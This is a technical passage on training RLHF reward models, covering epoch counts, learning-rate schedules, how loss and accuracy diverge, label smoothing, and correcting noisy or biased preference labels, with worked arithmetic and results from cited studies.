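Most recipes lower the learning rate as training goes on. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, the paper that introduced OpenAI's InstructGPT models, used a cosine schedule that ends at a tenth of the peak rate. At step t of a run planned for T steps, the rate as a fraction of its peak is

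0.1 + 0.45 × (1 + cos(πt/T)).

Suppose a team plans two epochs on this schedule and finds that the checkpoint at the end of the first epoch has the lowest held-out loss. The learning rate at that point is still 55% of its peak, whereas a run planned for one epoch would have ended at 10%. Both models have seen each comparison once, but the rate over that epoch averages 84% of the peak in the longer run and 55% in the shorter one, so the longer run has taken steps about 1.5 times as large on average. It has also missed the final stretch of small steps, in which the weights settle instead of jumping around a good solution.

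A mid-run checkpoint is therefore poor evidence of what a one-epoch run would achieve. It may look worse because the model has not settled, or because larger update steps have already led it to memorize more of the training data. If the best checkpoint falls well before the end, the team should repeat the run with a learning-rate schedule that ends at that point and compare the two models on held-out data.

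With a constant learning rate, a checkpoint saved partway through training matches the final model of a shorter run. Wang and colleagues held the rate fixed after 10 warm-up steps, so their checkpoint at step 50 was exactly what a 50-step run would have produced. However, no checkpoint gets the small final steps that a decaying rate provides. A compromise is to train at a constant rate, pick the best checkpoint, and train it briefly further while lowering the rate towards zero.

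### How loss can worsen while accuracy stays the same

Suppose a reward model ranks a share a of held-out pairs correctly, and every margin has the same size m, positive on the pairs it gets right and negative on the others. The Bradley-Terry loss is then

a × log(1 + e^(−m)) + (1 − a) × log(1 + e^m) = log(1 + e^(−m)) + (1 − a) × m.

If a reward model ranks 70% of pairs correctly and every margin has size 1, its average loss is 0.613. If further training triples every margin without changing the order of any pair, the average loss rises to 0.949. The loss on each correctly ranked pair falls from 0.313 to 0.049, but the loss on each wrongly ranked pair rises from 1.313 to 3.049.

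A model that gives every response the same score has learned nothing and has a loss of 0.693. The model with margins of 3 looks worse by loss, although it still ranks 70% of pairs correctly. At 70% accuracy, the loss is lowest, at 0.611, when the margin is about 0.85 and the model's confidence equals its accuracy. Beyond a margin of about 1.8, the loss exceeds 0.693. The loss can rise above this level even while accuracy improves. For example, at 72% accuracy and a margin of 3, it is 0.889.

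Real reward models show the same gap between loss and accuracy. Fang and colleagues trained two versions of a 1-billion-parameter model on preference pairs that ten other reward models had voted on, one using the vote shares and the other only the majority choice. On a benchmark of human votes on chatbot responses, the majority version was slightly more accurate, at 58.5% against 57.5%, but its loss was 1.23 against 0.76. The labels caused this difference, not the number of epochs, but it shows that loss can be a poor guide to how well a model ranks responses. On one of their other datasets, however, the 8-billion-parameter model trained on majority labels had the lower loss.

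One can tell overconfidence from worse ranking by dividing all of a checkpoint's held-out scores by the constant that minimizes its loss, then comparing checkpoints on this rescaled loss. In the example above, dividing by about 3.5 brings the loss from 0.949 back down to 0.611. If the ordinary loss rises from one checkpoint to the next but the rescaled loss does not, the scores have only grown larger. If the rescaled loss rises too, the model is ranking more pairs wrongly or has become especially confident about the pairs it gets wrong.

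Whether growth in the scores matters depends on how the team will use them. Best-of-n selects the same response when all scores grow by the same factor, so a team using it can choose the checkpoint by accuracy and ignore a rise in loss that comes only from the larger scale.

Reinforcement learning uses the size of the scores. The ideal solution given earlier depends on the scores only through r(x, y)/λ, so tripling them has the same effect as cutting the KL penalty λ to a third. A team that swaps in a checkpoint with margins three times as large and leaves λ at 0.06 is in effect training with λ = 0.02, and the policy will move further than intended. Standardizing the scores prevents this. In one experiment, Singhal and colleagues subtracted a running mean from each score and divided by a running standard deviation, which cancels any uniform growth.

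Standardizing the scores does not help when they grow unevenly. Suppose the reward model scores a bad response 0.5 above the runner-up, and an extra epoch raises this lead to 5 while the other scores hardly change. Best-of-n picks the bad response with or without the extra epoch. In reinforcement learning, the model with the extra epoch is much more harmful, because a larger lead produces larger updates towards the bad response. For training a policy, a checkpoint with a low rescaled loss is therefore better, even if its accuracy is a few tenths of a point lower.

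### The one-epoch rule

Stiennon and colleagues trained for a single epoch in 2020. In 2022, Ouyang and colleagues found that their 6-billion-parameter reward model quickly overfitted when trained for more than one epoch, and its validation loss clearly deteriorated. They had trained it on rankings of responses to 33,000 prompts, at a peak learning rate of 9 × 10⁻⁶. Changing that rate by up to 50% made little difference.

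"Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback" reports that a reward model can overfit within a single epoch. Annotators ranked between 4 and 9 responses to each prompt, which gives between 6 and 36 comparisons. When all the comparisons were shuffled together, each response took part in as many as eight separate updates during one pass, and the model overfitted. Putting all of a prompt's comparisons into the same update fixed this. It greatly improved validation accuracy as well as loss, so the overfitting had done more than make the model overconfident. Anyone training on ranked data should count how many updates each response takes part in, because one epoch of shuffled rankings can repeat a response as much as eight epochs of separate pairs.

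The same paper shows why a rising validation loss alone is a weak reason to stop. The team's supervised baselines, trained on responses written by annotators, also had a rising validation loss after one epoch. The team trained them for 16 epochs anyway, because further training improved both their reward-model scores and the ratings people gave them, which were closer than the loss to what the team wanted to improve.

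*HelpSteer2-Preference* provides stronger evidence for the rule. When Wang and colleagues trained Bradley-Terry models for more than one epoch, they saw much higher validation loss and lower accuracy on RewardBench. Growing margins could explain the higher loss, but not the lower accuracy.

However, some models in the same project saw the data more often. Annotators had also rated each response from 0 to 4 for helpfulness, and the team trained regression models for two epochs to predict these ratings. It then trained Bradley-Terry reward models on the preferences for one epoch, starting from one of the regression models. Although the ratings and preferences covered largely the same responses, these reward models did better than those trained on preferences alone. With the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss, the RewardBench score rose from 91.5 to 92.7.

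The harm seems to come from fitting the same win-or-lose labels repeatedly, since training on the same responses several times was evidently not harmful in itself. A plausible reason is that a rating gives the model a fixed target, whereas the Bradley-Terry loss keeps falling as the margin grows, even after a pair is in the right order. The project did not test this explanation.

Singhal and colleagues are the main early exception to the rule. They trained reward models of 7 billion parameters on three datasets of 18,000 to 100,000 comparisons and stopped when accuracy levelled off, usually after one or two epochs. They also ran five epochs to study how individual comparisons behave during training, and they mention in passing that held-out accuracy did not fall significantly even then. They give no figures for this, and they never used the five-epoch models to train a policy.

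Their study of the five-epoch runs suggests that accuracy held up because the models memorized little of their training data. For most training comparisons, the margin averaged over epochs two to five stayed close to zero. A model that had memorized its data would have had large positive margins on nearly all of it.

The runs also show that early stopping cannot detect a mistaken rule that works on the held-out set. When the reward models were confident, rightly or wrongly, they mostly favoured the longer response. Always choosing the longer response is correct on 56% to 63% of comparisons in the three datasets, so this shortcut raises held-out accuracy too.

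### One, two and three epochs compared

The most informative test of the one-epoch rule comes from the RewardBench 2 work, in which Malik and colleagues trained reward models for one, two and three epochs with two base models, two datasets and three learning rates. The Tulu dataset has 270,000 comparisons labelled by GPT-4o, and the Skywork dataset has 80,000 selected from existing collections. The last three columns give the average RewardBench 2 score.

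| Base model | Data | Learning rate | 1 epoch | 2 epochs | 3 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3 8B SFT | Tulu | 1 × 10⁻⁶ | 57.2 | 60.1 | 60.0 |
| Tulu 3 8B SFT | Tulu | 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 60.0 | 63.5 | 61.9 |
| Tulu 3 8B SFT | Tulu | 2 × 10⁻⁵ | 55.6 | 52.9 | 49.8 |
| Tulu 3 8B SFT | Skywork | 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 65.6 | 66.7 | 66.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct | Tulu | 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 63.4 | 63.7 | 62.2 |

The gains of 0.3 and 1.1 in the last two rows of this table could be chance, because in two cases elsewhere in the paper, reward models with identical listed settings differ by about a point. The gains of 2.9 and 3.5 at the two lower learning rates are probably real, and so are the losses at the highest rate. A third epoch never improved the average, though it raised the score in the ties domain at both lower rates on the Tulu data.

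The first three rows suggest that the number of epochs matters mainly through the total amount of training. Multiplying the learning rate by the number of epochs gives a rough measure of how far training can move the weights. Three epochs at 1 × 10⁻⁶ and one epoch at 3 × 10⁻⁶ have the same product, and both scored 60.0. Across all nine runs, the score rises to 63.5 as the product increases to 6 × 10⁻⁶, then falls to 61.9 at 9 × 10⁻⁶, 55.6 at 2 × 10⁻⁵ and eventually 49.8 at 6 × 10⁻⁵. The highest learning rate may also be harmful in itself, since one epoch at that rate scored below one epoch at either lower rate. Still, a team that finds a second epoch harmful should try a lower learning rate before concluding that its data can support only one epoch.

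After this sweep, the team dropped the third epoch and trained most of its 120 reward models for one or two. It then listed the best model for each of 18 combinations of base model and training data, and eight of these had trained for two epochs. The expected number would be about nine if the two settings were equally good and the team had tried them equally often, so this count shows that a second epoch is usually safe, but not that it is better.

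The paper also contains four pairs of reward models that differ only in the number of epochs and that the team tested with both best-of-16 selection and PPO training.

| Base model | Data | Learning rate | Epochs | Best-of-16 | After PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3 8B RL | Both | 1 × 10⁻⁶ | 1 → 2 | 51.7 → 52.4 | 59.9 → 59.8 |
| Tulu 3 8B SFT | Skywork | 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 1 → 2 | 49.2 → 50.0 | 58.5 → 57.0 |
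| Tulu 3 8B SFT | Tulu | 1 × 10⁻⁶ | 2 → 3 | 52.2 → 51.2 | 60.1 → 59.6 |
| Tulu 3 8B SFT | Tulu | 2 × 10⁻⁵ | 1 → 3 | 51.5 → 48.0 | 60.7 → 60.2 |

A second epoch slightly improved best-of-16 results in both cases, and a third made them worse. PPO results fell in all four pairs, but most of the drops were no larger than the 0.8- and 1.3-point differences between runs with identical listed settings. In the first pair, the second epoch raised the RewardBench 2 score by almost four points but did not improve the trained policy. For a team that will use PPO, the benchmark gains in the sweep are therefore a weak reason to train for another epoch.

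### Why the recipes disagree

Malik and colleagues note that the developers of several strong public reward models from 2024 trained them for two or more epochs but did not support the choice with experiments. The number of epochs still varies. In 2026, Fang and colleagues used two epochs for their three smaller datasets and one for their largest.

| Recipe | Year | Parameters | Comparisons | Learning rate | Measure watched | Epochs |
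|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ouyang and colleagues | 2022 | 6 billion | Up to 36 for each of 33,000 prompts | 9 × 10⁻⁶, cosine | Validation loss | 1 |
| Singhal and colleagues | 2023 | 7 billion | 18,000 to 100,000 | 1 × 10⁻⁵ | Held-out accuracy | Usually 1–2 |
| Wang and colleagues | 2024 | 70 billion | 6,766 | 1–3 × 10⁻⁶, constant | Validation loss, then RewardBench | 1 |
| Malik and colleagues | 2025 | 7–8 and 70 billion | 80,000, 270,000 or both | 1 × 10⁻⁶ to 2 × 10⁻⁵ | RewardBench 2 | 1 or 2 |
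| Fang and colleagues | 2026 | 1 to 8 billion | 8,000 to 20,000 | 1 × 10⁻⁵, cosine | Validation results | 2 |
| Fang and colleagues | 2026 | 1 to 8 billion | 40,000 | 1 × 10⁻⁵, cosine | Validation results | 1 |

**Learning rate** has the best experimental support as an explanation for why a second epoch sometimes helps and sometimes hurts. In the sweep by Malik and colleagues, the second epoch helped at two rates and hurt at a third, with the same base model and data. But learning rate cannot explain every case. The learning rate summed over all steps of one epoch is at least 16 times larger in Ouyang's recipe than in Wang's, yet both teams saw overfitting in the second epoch. Wang's model was more than ten times larger than Ouyang's, and larger models tend to memorize faster, but the recipes differ in too many ways to isolate the effect of size.

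Dataset size has not been tested as a separate cause. Wang's result fits the expectation that small datasets tolerate fewer passes, but Fang and colleagues gave their smaller datasets more passes, perhaps so that the models would get enough steps. In the sweep, the second epoch helped more on 270,000 comparisons than on 80,000 at the same learning rate, but the two datasets also came from different sources. A clean test would take random subsets of different sizes from one dataset and train on each for one epoch and for two.

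Singhal's reward models might have held up over five epochs because they were trained with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and learns a small correction to them. For a weight matrix of 4,096 by 4,096, a correction of rank 16 has 131,000 adjustable numbers instead of 16.8 million, or 0.8% as many. This leaves less room for memorization and is consistent with the near-zero margins on most training pairs. But those margins could equally mean that the preferences were hard to predict, since the standard reward model reached only 61.5% accuracy on one of the datasets. Singhal and colleagues used LoRA throughout, so their results cannot distinguish between these explanations.

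**The choice of measure** explains part of the disagreement. Ouyang and colleagues based their rule on loss and Singhal and colleagues based their remark on accuracy, and the arithmetic above shows that both can be right about the same model. Wang's experiment comes closest to testing this explanation, because it tracked both kinds of measure on the same models. Both got worse, as they did with the shuffled rankings in the InstructGPT work, so some second epochs do damage the ranking.

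Noisy labels may also explain why extra epochs cause overfitting. Gao and colleagues found that four epochs were no worse than one when a gold reward model supplied perfectly consistent labels, as expected if the harm came from memorizing annotators' mistakes. But Wang's models overfitted even though their labels were unusually clean, because the team had discarded comparisons on which annotators disagreed. Another possible cause is responses that appear in very few comparisons. The next section discusses both explanations.

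Because the causes are so uncertain, a direct comparison is worth running. For a model of about 8 billion parameters, a sensible starting point is a learning rate near 3 × 10⁻⁶ and two separate runs, one of one epoch and one of two, each with its own complete learning-rate schedule. At the 64 GPU-hours per epoch that Malik and colleagues needed, the two runs together take 192 GPU-hours, a quarter of what one of their PPO runs used. If the two models do equally well on the held-out comparisons and the best-of-n curve, the one-epoch model is the better choice, because it has had less opportunity to memorize the training data and retraining takes half as long when new comparisons arrive.

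## Softening and correcting noisy labels

Annotators disagree and make mistakes, so some recorded preferences are wrong. Each extra epoch makes the model more likely to memorize these errors, which may be one reason extra epochs do harm. A team can soften every label slightly, change the loss to account for a known error rate, or look for suspect labels and reverse them. All three methods work better on random errors than on mistakes that many annotators share.

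### Label smoothing limits the margin

The ordinary Bradley-Terry loss treats each recorded preference as certain. Label smoothing gives it a probability of 1 − ε instead, where ε is a small number such as 0.1. Write σ(m) for the Bradley-Terry probability at margin m. The smoothed loss on one comparison is

−(1 − ε) log σ(m) − ε log σ(−m).

Its slope with respect to m is σ(m) − (1 − ε), which is zero when the predicted probability equals the softened label. Solving for the margin gives

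m = ln((1 − ε) / ε).

At ε = 0.1, the smoothed loss is lowest at a margin of ln 9, or 2.20. That margin rises to 2.94 at ε = 0.05 and 4.60 at ε = 0.01. The ordinary loss has no best margin because it keeps falling as the margin grows.

Since log σ(−m) equals log σ(m) − m, the smoothed loss can also be written as

−log σ(m) + εm.

In *GRAM*, Wang, Gan and colleagues (2025) use this form to show that smoothing is a kind of regularization. It adds a penalty proportional to the margin, with the same slope ε on every comparison.

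This form also shows that smoothing does little about a wrong label. Suppose the label is wrong and the model scores the recorded winner 3 points below the other response. The ordinary loss pushes the scores towards the wrong order with a strength of 0.95, and the smoothed loss with a strength of 0.85. Smoothing limits how confident the model can become, but it does not find or correct wrong labels.

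### Allowing for a known error rate

Suppose every label has the same probability p of being reversed. Averaged over the reversals, the ordinary loss on the noisy labels equals the smoothed loss on the correct labels with smoothing parameter p. Smoothing the noisy labels by ε as well raises the effective smoothing to p + ε − 2pε, which is 0.18 when p and ε are both 0.1. On a pair with a clear winner, the margin that minimizes the expected loss then falls from 2.20 to 1.52.

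A loss correction works in the opposite direction. Write ℓ(m) for the ordinary loss −log σ(m), and train on

[(1 − p) ℓ(m) − p ℓ(−m)] / (1 − 2p).

The corrected loss, averaged over the random reversals, equals the ordinary loss on the correct labels. It is equivalent to label smoothing with a negative ε, which is −0.125 when the reversal rate p is 0.1. But the loss on any single comparison falls without limit as the margin grows, so a large network that sees each comparison several times may memorize labels faster with the correction than without it.

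Another approach includes the label error rate p in the predicted probability. The probability of the recorded label becomes (1 − p) σ(m) + p σ(−m), and training minimizes its negative logarithm. With p at 0.1, the gradient with respect to m has a magnitude of 0.26 instead of 0.95 for a label that the model contradicts by 3 points, and only 0.05 for one that it contradicts by 5 points. Labels that the model confidently contradicts therefore lose most of their influence, which helps if the model is right but makes its confident mistakes harder to correct.

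Both corrections require an estimate of p and assume that it is the same for every pair, but annotators err more often on close pairs than on obvious ones. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) reports trying standard methods for noisy labels and setting them aside for this reason, but gives no figures.

### One comparison against a thousand

A correct label can also mislead a model if it is the only evidence about a response. In *Iterative Data Smoothing*, Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2024) blame both overfitting and overoptimization on datasets that cover some responses thoroughly and others barely.

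The example has three responses, A, B and C, with true scores of 1, 0 and 0. Annotators choose with Bradley-Terry probabilities, so A has a 73% chance of beating either of the others. The dataset contains 1,000 comparisons of A with B and one of A with C.

The thousand comparisons put A's lead over B close to its true value of 1.0. C was compared only once, with A, and the ordinary loss keeps falling as the gap between their scores widens in the winner's favor, so the estimated gap is infinite. There is a 27% chance that C won, in which case it gets an infinitely higher score than A, and a policy trained hard against these scores will produce only C. Such accidents are more likely in a larger dataset. If ten responses like C are each compared with A once, the chance that at least one of them wins is 96%.

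Smoothing at ε = 0.1 caps the gap between A and C at 2.20 in either direction. It also shrinks the well-measured gap between A and B from 1.0 to 0.78, because A's share of wins over B becomes 0.9 × 0.731 + 0.1 × 0.269 = 0.685. If C won its comparison, it still has the highest score, so best-of-n selects it whenever it is sampled. The cap helps a little in reinforcement learning. If the policy starts with equal probabilities and the KL penalty is λ = 1, the optimal policy produces C 86% of the time instead of always.

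Early stopping does better here. Zhu and colleagues prove that after one step of training from equal scores, each response's score is proportional to its wins minus its losses. That difference is about 462 for A and either 1 or −1 for C, so A scores far higher than C whichever response won C's single comparison. This is a plausible reason why one epoch often works well.

The example exaggerates the problem for real reward models because it gives every response a separate score. A neural network scores a new response partly by its resemblance to others, so in a real dataset C is better understood as a rare kind of response than as a response that appears only once.

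### Iterative Data Smoothing

The algorithm that Zhu and colleagues propose softens each label by a different amount, depending on what the model has learned so far:

1. Start with the recorded labels, giving each recorded preference a probability of 1.
2. Train the reward model for one epoch on the current labels.
3. Use the model to predict the probability of each recorded preference.
4. Replace each label with (1 − β) × the old label + β × the prediction.
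5. Return to step 2, until the scores stop changing.

In the language-model experiments, β was 0.7. If the model gives a recorded preference a probability of 0.6 after the first epoch, the label softens from 1 to 0.72. If the model gives it only 0.2, the label drops to 0.44, which is below 0.5 and so reverses the preference.

The method relies on how fast scores change relative to labels. Nearly all the training signal in the example comes from comparisons of A with B, so their scores move apart before the labels soften much. C's single comparison has so little weight that its label moves to the model's prediction while C's score has hardly changed. The table shows where the algorithm settles if all scores start at zero, the updates are small and β is 4% of the learning rate.

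| Method | A's lead over B | A's lead over C if C won | A's lead over C if A won |
|---|---|---|---|
| True scores | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Ordinary loss | 1.00 | −∞ | +∞ |
| Smoothing, ε = 0.1 | 0.78 | −2.20 | 2.20 |
| Iterative Data Smoothing | 0.91 | 0.43 | 0.47 |

A scores higher than C in both cases, and A's lead over B is closer to its true value than with ordinary smoothing. Stopping ordinary training when A's lead over B reaches 0.91 gives almost the same scores, but with the algorithm, training settles there without anyone having to choose when to stop.

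Zhu and colleagues also prove that their algorithm makes all scores equal if it runs to convergence on unlimited data. The proof assumes that all comparisons of the same two responses share one softened label. When every comparison has its own label, as in the steps above, training can also settle at unequal scores, because it stops wherever the labels match the predictions. In either case, that advantage depends on how fast the labels change relative to the scores, so a team still needs held-out data to check it.

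The experiments are encouraging but limited. In a simulation with 10 or 20 options and only 60 comparisons, the held-out loss kept falling with the new algorithm but rose with ordinary training and with a method that subtracts a margin of uncertainty from each score. The simulation used a single random seed.

The language-model tests used a dialogue dataset relabelled by a gold reward model of 6 billion parameters, with labels drawn at random from its Bradley-Terry probabilities. With ordinary training, reward models of 125 million, 1 billion and 3 billion parameters began to overfit after one or two epochs, but with Iterative Data Smoothing the loss continued to fall. The team then used PPO to train a policy of 125 million parameters against the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss from each method. The gold score began to fall within a few thousand steps under the ordinary reward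 models, but kept rising under those trained with Iterative Data Smoothing. On a second dataset, of summaries, the two methods differed only slightly in loss and accuracy, but the resulting policies still differed clearly.

Gao and colleagues saw no harm from training for four epochs on perfectly consistent labels. Here, the gold model drew its labels at random, and overfitting appeared after one or two epochs. The experiments differ in other ways, but the contrast fits the idea that models overfit by memorizing noise.

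A bad set of labels predicted by the algorithm can damage the next epoch, so Zhu and colleagues went back to the best checkpoint at the end of each epoch. They compared their language models only with ones trained in the ordinary way, so it remains unclear whether the moving labels work better than a constant ε.

### Finding suspect labels and flipping them

Flipping requires a way to tell which labels are wrong. Wang, Zheng and colleagues trained ten reward models of 7 billion parameters on the same comparisons in different random orders. For each comparison, they averaged the ten margins and called the result the preference strength. A negative value means that the models, on average, gave a higher score to the response the annotator rejected.

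About a quarter of the training comparisons in HH-RLHF had a negative preference strength, and others had a strength close to zero. In one comparison with an average margin of 0.0027, the user asked for help setting up a running routine. One response asked "What kind of running are you interested in?" and the other asked what kind of program the user wanted.

To check the measure, the team had GPT-4 relabel the validation set and sorted the comparisons by strength. GPT-4 agreed with 16% of the original labels in the weakest group of 500, 54% in a group with strength near zero and 96% in the strongest group. The team also trained a separate reward model on each tenth of the training data, grouped by strength. Models trained on either of the two weakest tenths did worse than chance on the validation set, and those trained on the next two were right about half the time. Flipping the labels in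 the two weakest tenths made these comparisons useful for training.

The full-scale test compared ordinary training with several treatments, including flipping the suspect labels and softening them. On the original validation set, ordinary training reached the highest accuracy, at around 4,500 steps, and then declined. On the labels from GPT-4, its accuracy fluctuated, and the treated models were more stable and better overall. The original validation labels contained the same kind of errors as the training labels, so learning those errors raised a model's measured accuracy. A team that cleans its training data but not its validation data could easily conclude that cleaning makes the model worse.

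The team also trained policies with PPO and no KL penalty. The KL divergence rose sharply and erratically late in training with the untreated reward models, but steadily with the treated ones. GPT-4 judged the resulting responses to 100 harmful prompts and 100 ordinary ones. The treatments clearly improved responses to the harmful prompts, with a smaller improvement on the ordinary ones. GPT-4 had also supplied the cleaner validation labels, so these checks are not independent of each other.

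Many of the labels that ten models reject may be honest minority opinions rather than mistakes. Crowd workers and researchers agreed on only about 63% of HH-RLHF comparisons. If opinion split in the same way on every pair, that rate would put about a quarter of all labels in the minority, which is also the share with negative strength. Flipping these labels makes a pair on which people split three to one look unanimous, and the reward model becomes more confident than people are. In the experiments, predicted probabilities moved towards 0 and 1 about twice as fast with flipped labels as with the original ones.

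When several people have labelled each pair, the share of votes is a better target than a flipped label or a constant ε because it reflects how divided they were. But training on vote shares can slightly reduce accuracy, as it did for Fang and colleagues' models.

### How much smoothing helps

Tests of label smoothing on reward models have had mixed results. *B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021) tested it on a simulated walking robot. A simulated teacher compared clips of the robot's movements and gave the wrong answer 10% of the time. Smoothing with ε = 0.05 brought only marginal gains across five runs with 500 comparisons each. The reward models were tiny networks that scored movements, so the result is weak evidence about language models, but it shows that smoothing can help little even when errors are purely random.

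Wang, Zheng and colleagues found that the effect depends on the kind of comparison:

- On the strongest tenth of the data, the training loss quickly fell to zero while the validation loss rose. Smoothing prevented this and clearly improved accuracy.
- On near-ties, smoothing had almost no effect. The margins there are already far below the limit that it sets.
- On the weakest tenth, where most labels were probably wrong, both softening and flipping reduced the damage.

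Label smoothing therefore seems to help most on the comparisons whose labels are most certain. There it stops the model from driving the loss to zero by using an easy cue, such as a flat refusal of a harmful request.

*GRAM* (2025) makes the strongest case for smoothing, which it calls critical. Its generative reward model reads a prompt with two responses and predicts the letter A or B. The difference between the model's raw scores for the two letters replaces the margin. The model first learns to write pairs of responses without preference labels, then trains on labelled comparisons. The table gives the percentage accuracy of a 3-billion-parameter version with and without that first stage. Standard smoothing presumably spreads ε over the whole vocabulary, while GRAM's version gives all of it to the other letter.

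| First stage | Test data | No smoothing | Standard smoothing | GRAM's smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | Training source | 65.3 | 66.2 | 66.7 |
| No | RewardBench | 78.8 | 79.0 | 80.2 |
| Yes | Training source | 68.4 | 69.1 | 70.6 |
| Yes | RewardBench | 82.1 | 82.5 | 83.6 |

Smoothing helped in every row, but GRAM's version added only 1.4 to 2.2 points. "Critical" seems too strong a word, particularly as leaving out the first stage lowered the RewardBench score by 3.9 points. For an 8-billion-parameter generative model without the first stage, standard smoothing raised the RewardBench score from 80.0 to 80.7 but lowered accuracy on another benchmark, HHH-Alignment, from 80.3 to 79.5. It also raised the win rate of the policy trained with that model from 6.8% to 8.8%.

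Wang, Gan and colleagues also varied ε. Accuracy on data from the training source was highest at ε = 0.01, and accuracy on RewardBench was highest at 0.1. Values above 0.1 reduced accuracy on both. A team that tunes ε only on comparisons from its training source may therefore choose too little smoothing for unfamiliar responses. Wang, Gan and colleagues did not test smoothing on scalar reward models, although the loss has the same form for them. A later section compares smoothing with other techniques on unfamiliar data.

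Label smoothing adds no compute to a training run, so a team can train one model with ε = 0 and another with ε = 0.1 to test it. Accuracy and the best-of-n curve give a fairer comparison than loss, because smoothing reduces a model's margins by design.

### What random errors do to a reward model

If chance reverses a share p of the labels, a pair with a true preference probability of P produces the expected label with probability

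½ + (1 − 2p)(P − ½).

When 30% of labels are reversed at random (p = 0.3), a 90% preference appears in the data as a 66% preference. The ideal margin shrinks from 2.20 to 0.66, but the better response still wins most of the recorded comparisons. A model with enough data can therefore learn the correct order as long as fewer than half the labels are reversed, although the errors slow its learning.

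In *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024) reversed randomly chosen labels in four preference datasets and trained reward models of 350 million to 7 billion parameters on them. They conclude that performance holds up until 30% to 40% of labels are reversed. With 30% reversed, the reward model kept between 85% and 95% of its best accuracy in 15 of the 16 combinations of model and dataset.

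These percentages understate the damage, since a model that guesses at random still gets half the pairs right. A model that keeps 90% of a best accuracy of 70% falls to 63%, more than a third of the way back to chance. The exception was a 7-billion-parameter model trained on HH-RLHF, which kept only 79%, enough to take an accuracy of 70% down to 55%. The added errors also came on top of those already in the data. If a fifth of the original labels were wrong, reversing 30% of all labels at random would make 38% of them wrong.

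Reversing more labels moved the predicted probabilities towards 0.5, as the formula implies, and this improved calibration. For one dataset and model, the expected calibration error fell from 18.3% with the original labels to 8.6% with 30% of them reversed, so a low calibration error does not show that the labels are clean.

Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, reversed up to half the labels in HH-RLHF's 160,800 training comparisons and trained two kinds of reward model for one epoch, one with 86 million parameters and the other with 2 billion. The average margin on unaltered test pairs halved when about 16% of labels were reversed for the smaller model and about 33% for the larger. Yet the smaller model's accuracy stayed above 61% with 30% of labels reversed. With 10% reversed, its accuracy fell by only 0.9 percentage points, although its choices on 11% of test pairs differed from those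 of the model trained on the original labels. Most of these changes cancelled out, with roughly 6% of pairs going from right to wrong and 5% from wrong to right.

Shrinking all the margins by the same factor would do little harm, but Wu's other results show that the reversed labels did more damage than that. The correlation between a response's score and its length rose from 0.16 with the original labels to 0.29 with 30% reversed, so the noisier models relied more on length. When he used the models to choose among up to 64 responses, the gain in quality, as judged by the clean model, shrank as the share of reversed labels grew and disappeared at 50%. Every model's own scores kept rising with the number of responses, including those of the model trained with half the labels reversed.

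Held-out accuracy is therefore a poor way to detect noisy labels. A drop in the average margin is a more sensitive sign, but only if the team has an earlier model trained on cleaner labels to compare with. A later section covers averaging the weights of several reward models, which may also protect against corrupted labels.

### Mistakes that annotators share

Everything so far assumes that errors are independent. Suppose that the longer of two answers is worse in 30% of pairs, but annotators nearly always choose the longer one. The error rate is about the same as in the experiments above, but the errors now depend on length. A reward model can learn "longer is better" and match nearly all the training and held-out labels. More comparisons from the same annotators will make the model more confident in this rule, not correct it.

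The remedies in this section do not help with such a bias, and some make it worse. Smoothing limits how much higher the longer answer scores, but it still scores higher. Correcting for a known error rate of 30% widens the margin in favor of the longer answer. If ten reward models vote on which labels are suspect, they will all have learned the bias, so they will flag the few cases in which an annotator preferred a better but shorter answer. Flipping those labels removes the only evidence against the bias. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that their method addresses the variance of preference data and that bias may also contribute to overfitting and overoptimization.

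Wu tested concentrated errors by reversing the labels of 30% of pairs, chosen by margin. Reversing the pairs with the largest margins did little damage to the reward models, but reversing those with the smallest margins nearly destroyed the signal. In the second case, the smaller model disagreed with the model trained on clean labels on 40% of test pairs, compared with 20% when the same share of labels was reversed at random.

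This is hard to reconcile with the finding by Wang, Zheng and colleagues that a reward model learns almost nothing from near-ties. If the labels of close pairs were random, reversing them would do no harm. The two studies may have used different thresholds to separate close pairs from clear ones. Until someone resolves this conflict, it would be unwise to assume that errors on close pairs are harmless.

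Errors on close pairs are also easy to cause. In another of Wu's experiments, 50 people compared responses from HH-RLHF, and on some trials the next page showed them the response they had rejected as if they had chosen it. They failed to object in 91% of 200 such trials, and many wrote reasons for preferring it. This suggests that many of these preferences are weak enough for wording, layout or response order to change them, and such influences push many annotators the same way. The 91% is not an error rate for preference labels, because the switch came after the choice.

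A team can find a shared bias by having different people, preferably experts with more time, relabel a few hundred comparisons without seeing the original labels. The direction of the disagreements matters more than their number. If the new labels favour the shorter response in about half of the disagreements, the errors are probably random with respect to length, and smoothing or more data may be enough. If they favour it in 80% of the disagreements, the team needs new labels for the affected pairs. The same check works for other suspected causes, such as a confident tone, position on the screen or the individual annotator.

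## Adding penalties on weights, internal features and score size

Label smoothing acts like a small penalty on the margin. A team can penalize other properties of the reward model in the same way, by training on

Bradley-Terry loss + λ × penalty,

where λ sets the strength. Penalties on the weights mainly limit memorization. Penalties on internal features try to preserve what the language model learned in pretraining, so that the reward model copes better with unfamiliar text. Penalties on the scores limit their size or fix their zero point.

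### Weight decay, dropout and low-rank fine-tuning

Weight decay penalizes the sum of squared weights. Most optimizers apply it directly, multiplying every weight by 1 − ηβ at each step, where η is the learning rate and β the decay coefficient. This suits networks trained from scratch, but a reward model starts from pretrained weights. *Would I Lie To You?* (2024), a paper on adding reward heads to language models, warns that pulling every weight towards zero can make a fine-tuned model forget earlier abilities. The paper's alternative, prior regularization, pulls the weights towards their pretrained values.

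In a typical run, ordinary weight decay is too weak to do much harm or good. One epoch of 270,000 comparisons in batches of 128 takes about 2,100 steps. At a constant learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁶ and a β of 0.1, the decay shrinks each weight by 0.06% over the epoch. A weight of 0.02 loses about 0.00001, while the training updates can move it by up to about 0.006. β would have to be around 160 for the decay to matter, and that would shrink every pretrained weight by almost two-thirds. Pulling the weights towards their pretrained values at that strength would be reasonable, because the penalty acts only on what training has changed, but it requires a second copy of the weights in memory. A team can leave ordinary weight decay at its default and tune other settings instead.

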